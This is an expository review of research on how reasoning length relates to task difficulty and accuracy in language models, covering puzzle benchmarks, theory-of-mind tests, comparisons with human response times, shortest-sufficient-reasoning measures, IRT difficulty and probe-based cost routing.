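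A repeat experiment suggests that this early failure was specific to the models originally tested. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, or with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

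The likely reason is that a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings but no search. A larger version of the same puzzle can therefore be easier if another setting changes with it.

Lawsen also argued that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves is too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13, and some models' outputs include a note that the list has been cut short. But Lawsen accepts that the failures began well below this limit, at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves required. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Lawsen's objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves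 at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often repeated the same positions without breaking a rule.

A better objection is that scoring complete lists makes small errors look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is:

$$P(\text{solved})=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

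DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% with eight disks corresponds to a $p$ of 0.993. Keeping that value for every size gives:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of solving the puzzle | 81% | 66% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

This imaginary model is equally good at every move, but its accuracy seems to collapse between seven and nine disks, because each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers evidence that something similar happens in real models. The researchers kept the number of disks at ten and varied how many of the opening moves they asked for. They also numbered the disks at random so that models could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, as expected if small random errors accumulate. The number of disks can't have caused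 the fall, because it never changed.

Shojaee and colleagues reject this explanation because DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they turned off the random choice of tokens. However, a model can make mistakes without any randomness in its output. In blocks world, R1 failed completely with four blocks when random choice was off. With it on, R1 had scored 44.1% at that size and did not fail completely until 30 blocks. The point of failure can evidently move a long way without any change in the puzzle. Their better evidence is that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same place in both.

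The two sides also disagree about what to conclude from written procedures. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. This shows that the models know the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the procedure in the prompt did not help on either the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping. For checker jumping, though, the procedure only told the model to try each legal move and back up from dead ends. The model still had to do all of the search, so that result provides little evidence about how well models follow a given set of steps.

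### Later models on the same puzzles

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a strategy for checker jumping that shows how to avoid dead ends, and had them make each move in a separate call that contained only the current position. When repeated answers for a move disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from that position and the one before it, and they used the most common answer. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The earlier models had failed with four of each colour, but they had to find the whole solution in one response. The new method also used about 43 million tokens per solution for the largest puzzles.

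The remaining errors clustered on a few moves, which differed between models. Most came from miscopying the row of checkers, such as leaving one R out of a long run of Rs. Larger puzzles contain longer runs, so they are harder partly because of how the position is written down. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but did not test this. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8% with up to 12 disks. Voting can correct errors that rare. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had used voting, with each call making one move, to complete a puzzle of about a million moves without an error.

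Without such help, models still fail as puzzles grow. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at up to six levels of difficulty. All six models solved the Tower of Hanoi at the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved it at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro kept solving checker jumping at harder levels than the other models did, and it and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the rest on river crossing. The researchers treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also use the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts an abrupt drop even if the way the model reasons doesn't change.

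The upper boundary, beyond which models fail even with thinking, has therefore moved. Models now routinely solve crossings with three pairs, which they used to fail, and in checker jumping they have gone from four checkers a side to 17 with a strategy and many calls. Progress on the Tower of Hanoi in a single response is less clear. These later studies didn't compare the same model with thinking on and off, so they can't show whether the lower boundary, where thinking starts to help, has moved too. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones can probably solve larger puzzles.

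### More effort on theory-of-mind questions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Researchers can make questions that test it harder by nesting beliefs. An order 0 question is about where an object really is, an order 1 question is about where Anna thinks it is, and an order 2 question is about where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three benchmarks. HiToM goes up to order 4, ToMATO up to order 2, and ToMBench needs only order 1. On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. On the two simpler benchmarks, reasoning effort made almost no difference. This reverses the pattern on small puzzles, where thinking did not help or did harm because the task was too easy to need it.

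The scores for each order of HiToM show that the pattern depends on the model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, or from thinking off to thinking on for Qwen3:

| Comparison | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | +1 | +11 | −9 | −34 | −41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | +1 | −11 | −13 | −16 |
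| Qwen3-32B | +3 | +15 | +5 | +20 | +4 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | +2 | +22 | +16 | +22 | +8 |

The questions are the same in every row, so their difficulty alone can't explain why reasoning hurt the first two and helped the others. A question's order also tracks difficulty better for some models than for others. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65% at order 1 and 61% at order 4, so the extra nesting barely made the questions harder for it.

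Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning on social questions adds noise and can replace a correct first impression. A simpler possibility is that many of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM hit the output limit before the model reached a conclusion. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and most of these wrong answers were 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when it was stopped after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made to answer, compared with 48.1% when it thought freely, but both explanations predict that result.

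Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%, so reasoning itself was not the problem. If the output limit caused the losses, harder questions did worse only because they led to longer reasoning, and raising the limit should remove most of the effect.

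## Length of reasoning as a measure of difficulty

Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so length could serve as a proxy for difficulty. It is available for every answer and requires no answer key. Zhu and colleagues used it to compare whole datasets, but the lengths of GPT-3.5's rationales were unrelated to the accuracy gain from reasoning. Length may be a better proxy in reasoning models, because training that rewards right answers could teach them to write more on questions that need more reasoning. Testing this requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of the model, such as the time people take or the number of steps in a search.

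### Reasoning tokens and human response times

Psychologists often use response time as a sign of mental effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's reasoning. The version published in *PNAS* covers seven types of problem, including arithmetic, logic and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

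Within each type of problem, DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average. Across the seven types, average token counts and average response times correlated at 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both.

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on seven points, and the task types differ in format as well as difficulty. People can read a sum in a moment but need much longer to inspect a set of coloured grids, which a model needs many tokens just to describe. The correlation of 0.57 avoids most of this problem, and it implies that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in human times.

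*PNAS* then published three critical letters, which Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarize:

- Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about trivial problems such as 2 + 2. They concluded that token counts may reflect a habit of wordiness learned in training.
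- Hu argued that the written reasoning may influence the text that follows it without showing what the model actually computes.
- Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike.

De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim only a match in how effort varies between problems, not a shared mechanism. Such a match is enough to use reasoning length as a proxy for difficulty. The objection from Vankov and colleagues matters more, because if reasoning length reflects a habit tied to familiar kinds of problem, it would be a misleading measure of difficulty on unfamiliar ones.

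Hu and Wang tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at three effort settings on six of the seven types of problem. The correlation with human times was nearly identical at all three settings. But they had written that such a result would be uninformative if the effort setting did not change the length of the reasoning, and on arithmetic the length barely changed.

The comparisons within arithmetic are more useful because the sums differ in only one respect, such as whether they involve carrying or whether they have two numbers or three. The harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, although these are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings. A third number also gives the model more to write out, so the extra tokens could reflect a longer sum rather than a harder one. Carrying is a cleaner test because it doesn't lengthen the question. It slowed people down on sums written in digits but had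 no reliable effect on sums written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern.

Averaging over questions can also hide a difference between people and models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that on the same question, models write more when they get it wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time when they get it wrong.

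### Controlling for the length of the question

Long questions take longer to read and give a model more to restate, so they could produce a correlation between people's response times and a model's token counts even if difficulty played no part. Arthur (2026) removed this effect statistically in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for an observation. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The participant decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the correct answer according to the answer key.

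Arthur gave 160 such items to 120 people, each of whom saw 40. Item length correlated with response time at 0.67, so the worry about length was justified. After both response times and token counts were adjusted for length, they still correlated at 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. Token counts therefore account for 5% to 30% of the remaining variation in human response times.

The correlation is weak partly because it relies on one attempt. When Arthur averaged GPT-OSS-20B's token counts over 25 attempts, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A researcher who uses length to rank questions should also average over several attempts.

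The study offers less support for the idea that training a model to reason creates the link. DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training, had a correlation of 0.20 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33, but the difference could be due to chance. The answer key may also be debatable in places. On the items R1 got wrong, people agreed with the key only 48% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed.

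### Setting the difficulty in advance

Response time is only a stand-in for difficulty, so Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, made some decisions harder by design. In the study, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts shared a format but varied in their slurs, topic, author and replies. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, but harder when both contain the same slur or neither contains one, because the obvious cue is gone.

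People took 31% longer on pairs with matching slurs, and the models wrote from 51% more (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% more (Qwen 3.5 9B). The correlation between response time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 combinations of slurs.

Averaging can inflate correlations, but when Davidson checked for this by sorting the pairs into random groups, the correlation stayed at 0.14 to 0.19. The low figure for single decisions is partly due to noise in the human times, since each pair had only one human judge. Even a prediction based on all the features Davidson varied would correlate with single response times at only about 0.26.

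So reasoning length can be a good guide to which kinds of decision are hard, even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular decision is. Length here probably reflects the number of considerations to weigh. Gemini's summaries of its reasoning mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of the pairs with matching slurs, compared with 78% of the other pairs. The experiment can't show whether the extra reasoning was useful, because the task has no right answers.

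### Mazes with a known amount of search

The case against using length to measure difficulty relies on a problem whose difficulty can be counted exactly. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (September 2025) trained a model to find routes through mazes on a 30×30 grid by imitating A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and, at each step, picks the one with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps left to the goal. The estimate ignores walls and counts only the rows and columns still to cross.

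The researchers recorded every operation as a line of text, giving the cell and its two numbers. The length of this record is proportional to the amount of search, so every maze has a correct length for its reasoning. They generated 500,000 mazes, all with Wilson's algorithm, and trained a model from scratch on these mazes alone to write the record and then the route. The model had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens.

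The model solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the type it was trained on, and the length of its reasoning visibly followed the amount of search that A\* needed. When the researchers gave it 100 grids with no walls, it solved five. On some of the easiest, it kept writing up to the limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a route. The researchers also tested mazes from other generators and found no relation between reasoning length and the true amount of search on the types that differed most from the training mazes. They concluded that length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs.

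The statistics are less precise than this conclusion. Palod and colleagues rely on scatter plots and treat distance from the line of equal lengths as a lack of correlation. But a model that always wrote twice as much as A\* would miss that line on every maze, even though the two lengths would be perfectly correlated. Correlation coefficients for each type of maze would have shown how closely the lengths were related.

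Empty grids are easy for A\* because it never runs into a dead end there, but they were unfamiliar to the model. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes with a single route between any two points, so the model had never seen an open space with many equally good routes. It failed on 95% of the empty grids but only 20% of the new mazes of the familiar type, so by that measure the empty grids were much harder for it. Its long reasoning was misleading about how much search the grids required, but it was a fairly accurate sign that the model was struggling.

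### From a small model to large ones

Some of this should carry over to large models. A language model's reasoning isn't guaranteed to be as long as the problem requires, and familiarity can affect length in any model. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this was true of GPT-3.5's rationales.

However, the maze model differs from large reasoning models in two ways that affect this result. It was trained on one type of maze, so almost everything else is unfamiliar to it, whereas a large model has been trained on a great variety of problems. The maze model also learned only by copying and was never rewarded for a right answer, so nothing in its training encouraged it to stop once it had done enough. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which copying weakened the link between reasoning length and human response times. The correlation averaged 0.64 for reasoning models trained with rewards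 and 0.34 for smaller models trained to imitate their reasoning.

Tests of larger models show a partial link between reasoning length and difficulty. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment with ten reasoning models on 40 tasks, each with 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Most of the models wrote more as the versions got harder. The exception was the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which wrote less on harder language tasks. A second test joined two unrelated mathematics questions into one. If length measured the work required, the reasoning for the joined question should be about as long as the reasoning for the two separate questions combined, but this was not true of any of the ten models.

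*Critical Thinking* (2025) separates the effects of two things that could make a problem harder, the number of steps and the number of possible states. Its tasks are based on finite automata, simple machines that move from one state to another as they read a series of symbols. The reasoning length at which a model was most likely to be right grew with the number of moves the machine makes but not with the number of states it has. This length therefore seems to track sequential steps, which are one of several things people mean by difficulty.

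### Made-up words and very hard questions

Reasoning length may also be a poor measure of difficulty when people and models find different things hard. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used invented words that look Italian. In one experiment, people and models decided whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and in the other they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. The researchers compared human response times with the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, with two prompts for each model.

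Only one of the eight correlations was significant, at 0.28, and eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. But each experiment had just 50 items, so a test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with people significantly more often than chance. People seem to judge made-up words by fragments that resemble real ones, and a model that splits the words differently may not detect the cue that makes a choice easy or hard.

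In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning on mathematics questions gets longer with difficulty only up to a point. They sampled ten answers per question from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaler and R1-Distill, the small model that was the exception in the ten-model test. They called a question easy for a model if all ten answers were right and hard if all ten were wrong. On average, the easy questions had the shortest reasoning and the hard ones the longest.

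The pattern breaks down among the hard questions. These are the average token counts on MATH:

| Questions | DeepScaler | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Both models always right | 1,691 | 2,323 |
| Only DeepScaler always wrong | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Only R1-Distill always wrong | 6,646 | 7,387 |
| Both models always wrong | 5,846 | 6,500 |

Both models wrote more on the questions that only R1-Distill always got wrong than on the questions that neither model ever solved, which should be the hardest. Su and colleagues suggest that the models either fail to recognize very hard questions or lack the knowledge to benefit from writing more.

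The limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt makes these results harder to interpret. R1-Distill's attempts averaged 7,387 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. We don't know how long those attempts would have been without it, and some of the wrong answers may be unfinished. The limit also helps to explain the strong negative correlations between length and accuracy on MATH (−0.68 and −0.72), because attempts that are cut off are long and count as wrong.

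But a token limit can't explain why the reasoning was shorter on the questions that both models failed. Errors in the answer key might explain it, since a model can solve a question quickly and still be marked wrong every time. DeepScaler's reasoning was also shorter on such questions in GSM8K, where its average lengths were far below the limit. It averaged 3,827 tokens on the questions that only it always failed and 2,752 on those that both models always failed.

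### The shortest reasoning that suffices

Models often write more reasoning than they need to answer a question. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The total length of a model's reasoning therefore includes unneeded text as well as the work a question requires.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, propose a measure that counts only the required part. They let a model reason as usual, then cut the reasoning after each line. At each cut they add a sentence announcing that the answer has just become clear, which forces the model to answer. The first cut comes before any reasoning at all. The difficulty of the question for that model is the smallest number of lines after which the forced answer is right:

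$$\tau=\min\{\,i\in\{0,1,\dots,N\}:\hat y_i=y\,\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of lines in the full reasoning, $\hat y_i$ is the forced answer after line $i$, and $y$ is the right answer. Suppose a model writes 20 lines, and its forced answers are wrong through line 3 and right at line 4. The difficulty $\tau$ is then 4, whatever happens in the 16 lines that follow. If no forced answer is right, $\tau$ is undefined.

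Caldarella and colleagues applied this mainly to models that take images as well as text. On the questions that the models could solve, $\tau$ was often zero, even on benchmarks thought to require a lot of reasoning. The models kept writing anyway, and sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised average accuracy by nearly 10 points, but in practice this requires already knowing the answer. The researchers conclude that total length is a poor proxy for difficulty.

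Guessing makes $\tau$ too low on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that knows nothing will be right at the first cut on a quarter of the questions, which then count as needing no reasoning. If it guessed afresh at each cut, it would be right at least once by the fifth cut on 76% of questions. Caldarella and colleagues point out that models lost a right answer more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing should produce. That is a reasonable defence of their finding that models reason past right answers, but lucky guesses still give some questions a $\tau$ of zero. Requiring the forced answer to be right in most of several attempts at each cut would remove those cases.

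Early answers may also be less common on text-only questions that need specialist knowledge. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of a reasoning trace and found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro rose with the length of the portion.

### What the shortest length shows about the need for reasoning

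Of all the measures of length, this one most directly indicates when reasoning is needed. If $\tau$ is zero, the model is right without reasoning, so reasoning can only leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong. If $\tau$ is positive, the model needs some reasoning to get the question right. If $\tau$ is undefined, the reasoning the model wrote was not enough to reach the right answer.

The accuracy gain from reasoning follows from these groups. It equals the share of questions with a positive $\tau$, minus the share on which the model reached a right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one:

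$$\text{gain}=P(\tau>0\text{ and defined})-P(\text{reached, then lost})$$

Both parts can be calculated from the scores Caldarella and colleagues publish. These are the results for MM-Eureka, one of their image models, as percentages of all questions. AI2D tests understanding of diagrams, VMCBench and MMStar contain general questions about images, and the other two sets are mathematical.

| Benchmark | Right without reasoning | First right after some reasoning | Reached, then lost | Gain from reasoning |
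|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 82.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| VMCBench | 75.8 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| MathVista | 67.9 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| MMStar | 60.3 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| MathVerse | 38.6 | 20.9 | 11.3 | 9.6 |

As the difficulty explanation predicts, the gain is largest on MathVerse, where MM-Eureka does worst without reasoning. Of the questions it got wrong without reasoning, the model later answered 32% correctly in AI2D, 42% in VMCBench, 45% in MathVista, 28% in MMStar and 34% in MathVerse. These shares do not rise as the benchmarks get harder. The gain on MathVerse is therefore larger because the model had more wrong answers to correct there. The 18-task study can be read the same way.

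Harm is not concentrated on the easy benchmarks either. MM-Eureka ended with a wrong answer on 6% of the AI2D questions for which it had reached the right answer at some point, and on 19% of such questions in MathVerse.

Using the measure to predict accuracy without reasoning is circular, because the share of questions with a $\tau$ of zero is the same quantity, as long as the researcher forces the answers in the same way. Also by definition, reasoning can't raise accuracy on those questions. Measuring $\tau$ in one run and accuracy in another would remove errors due to chance, but both would still measure the same ability.

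A version that needs less compute avoids this overlap. The researcher samples many complete attempts at a question and takes the lowest token count among the correct ones. Every attempt includes reasoning, so the measure does not include accuracy without reasoning, and a correlation between the two would be new information. If a short piece of reasoning is enough to answer a question, the model may also be able to answer it with none.

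However, the length of the shortest correct attempt also depends on how many attempts were correct. Suppose that correct attempts at two questions are equally likely to have any length from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. If the model solves one question in nine of ten attempts, its shortest correct attempt will average 1,200 tokens. If it solves the other in only one of ten, the average will be 2,000. The second question will look harder only because the model solves it less often, since correct attempts at both questions tend to be equally long. Taking the shortest of the same number of correct attempts for every question would correct this.

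Neither version of the measure assigns a value to questions that a model never gets right. When averaging over a benchmark, Caldarella and colleagues use the full length of the reasoning for these questions, which brings back the wordiness that the measure was meant to exclude. Leaving the questions out would remove the hardest part of the benchmark.

Predicting the required length for new questions is a stricter test, because the answers are not available in advance. *Critical Thinking* predicted the best length for each new automaton problem and discarded answers of other lengths, which consistently raised accuracy. But the researchers knew the exact structure of these problems, and ordinary benchmark questions rarely come with a count of the steps they need.

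## Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Few benchmark questions come with a count of the steps they need, but many have a difficulty label assigned by people, such as a school grade or a level from 1 to 5. These labels don't depend on the model being tested, so they avoid the shared-term problem. However, they may not measure what is hard for a model.

### Human measures and the results of thousands of models

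Kordi and colleagues checked whether human measures of difficulty ranked questions in the same order as their IRT scores, which rest only on the results of thousands of models from a public leaderboard. The rank correlations varied widely:

| Human measure | Dataset | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
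| Answer length | MuSR (murder mysteries and similar puzzles) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

On the ARC science questions, every human measure of difficulty had a weak positive correlation with difficulty for models. The measures included school grade, experts' ratings (easy, medium or hard), and two scales for the kind of thinking a question requires. Kordi and colleagues conclude that difficulty for models differs from what people consider hard.

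The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the measures do not record what people find hard. Answer length and the number of steps are features of the text, and even an expert's rating is a guess about how students would do. A low correlation between one of these measures and difficulty for models could mean that models and people find different tasks hard, or that the measure also predicts difficulty for people poorly.

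The figure of −0.08 is also limited because the leaderboard uses only 1,324 MATH problems, all from level 5, the hardest. Difficulty varies less within one level, which leaves less for the number of steps to predict, so the correlation could be much higher across all of MATH.

The leaderboard also scores multiple-choice sets such as ARC and MMLU-Pro by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model writes no reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH, models write out their working. The IRT scores for MMLU-Pro therefore measure how hard the questions are to answer directly, which may differ from how hard they are for a model that reasons first.

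### Students and models on the same questions

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using people's actual results. Its nearly 4,000 questions come from the American Mathematics Competitions, contests for school students, and each has an IRT difficulty estimated from the contestants' results. The researchers also measured models' success rates on these questions, with 50 attempts per question for two small Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three levels of reasoning effort.

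They wanted to know whether a model's internal state already contains information about either kind of difficulty before the model writes anything. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat d=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_Dh_D$$

The $h$ values are the $D$ activations from one layer at a position just after the question, and $\hat d$ is the predicted difficulty. The researchers fitted the weights on 640 questions with known difficulty, used another 160 to choose the layer and position, and tested the probe on 2,975 new questions. A good prediction shows that the activations contain information about difficulty in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

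For comparison, they also made predictions from the words in the question alone. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values:

| What is predicted, and from what | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, from activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, from words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
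| Model's success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Difficulty for students was easy to predict from every model's activations. Much of it could also be predicted from the wording of the problems, perhaps because terms like "logarithm" appear mainly in contests for older students. A model's own success was harder to predict, and for GPT-OSS the correlation between predicted and actual success fell as reasoning effort rose.

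Part of that fall probably comes from how the researchers measured success. With more effort the model solves more questions, so its success rates cluster near 100%, and five attempts per question are too few to distinguish them. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of getting it right in all five attempts. The predictions from words, which don't use the activations, also got worse, as one would expect if there was less variation left to predict.

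However, having too few attempts per question can't explain the whole gap between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. The Qwen models had 50 attempts at each question, and their success was still much harder to predict than difficulty for students.

### How reasoning changes the order of questions

The correlation between difficulty for students and the probe's prediction of difficulty for GPT-OSS also fell as the model reasoned more, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The bunching of success rates may have contributed here too, since it gives the probe less to learn from. At every level of effort, though, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did.

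Reasoning could itself cause this divergence. If it made every question easier to the same degree, the order of the questions would not change, and human labels would be as good a guide as before. But reasoning helps most with questions that take many steps, provided the model can carry out each one reliably. Long algebra is hard for students, who run out of time and make slips, but it can become easy for a model that writes out its working. A short question with misleading wording may stay hard. Four imaginary questions show the effect:

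| Question | Students right | Model right, no reasoning | Model right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sum | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| Short question with misleading wording | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Long algebra problem | 40% | 25% | 98% |
| Long count of possible cases | 20% | 10% | 96% |

Without reasoning, the order of difficulty is the same for the model as for the students, so the rank correlation is 1. With reasoning, it drops to 0.4. A human label can therefore be a valid proxy for difficulty when a model answers directly but a poor one when it reasons. In this example, the label would still predict the gain from reasoning fairly well, because it tracks the model's accuracy without reasoning, but it would poorly predict which questions the model still gets wrong with reasoning.

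Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS wrote more on questions that were hard for students, even ones well within its ability, and that this pattern became stronger at higher effort. This fits the link between token counts and human response times. The researchers conclude that length reflects difficulty for people rather than the model's own chance of failing. But the output also got longer as the model's success rate fell, so length tracks both to some extent. Comparing questions with the same success rate but different difficulty for students would separate the two.

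More reasoning can also make a model worse at judging what is hard for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. It measured agreement with the official labels by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 scored 0.410 at minimal reasoning effort, but 0.198 at medium and 0.217 at high.

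At medium effort, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard. Yet it ranked the questions almost as well as at minimal effort, with a rank correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.52. It had mostly shifted its labels towards "easy". In a separate test, telling it to take the role of a weak student raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433. Wang and colleagues suggest that capable models suffer from the curse of knowledge, the tendency to overlook how hard something is for those who know less.

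### Deciding when to pay for more reasoning

Predictions of a model's own success have a practical use in routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router with five options: two models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i-\lambda\,\hat c_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the router has a cheap option with a cost of 0.1 and an expensive one with a cost of 1. If their chances of success are 90% and 97%, they score 0.88 and 0.77, and the router picks the cheap one. If the chances are 30% and 80%, the scores are 0.28 and 0.60, and it picks the expensive one.

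On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the same model's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. (The reported saving is 37%, but those prices imply 34%.) On GSM8K, it chose the small Qwen model, which got 94.5% right for $0.34. GPT-OSS at high effort got 94.4% right for $2.40, so the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy.

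These savings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and reported the saving at a point where accuracy matched the best model, whereas a user would have to choose $\lambda$ in advance. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions. Still, the results show why a general difficulty score is not enough to decide when reasoning is worthwhile. That decision depends on how much a model's chance of answering correctly changes between a little reasoning and a lot, and the change can be zero even for a question that most students get wrong.

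### Difficulty ratings in mathematics

Human ratings also correlated modestly with difficulty for models that reason. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 models answer 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. All the models wrote out their reasoning without being told to. The IRT difficulty estimated from their answers had a rank correlation of 0.34 with DeepMath's difficulty ratings, so the ratings account for about 12% of the variation in rank.

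These ratings follow a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. However, researchers often have a language model apply the scale, so the ratings may not come directly from people. Capable models tend to underestimate how hard problems are for students, which is a reason to be careful with ratings made this way. DeepMath also consists mainly of hard problems, and a wider range of difficulty would probably give a higher correlation.

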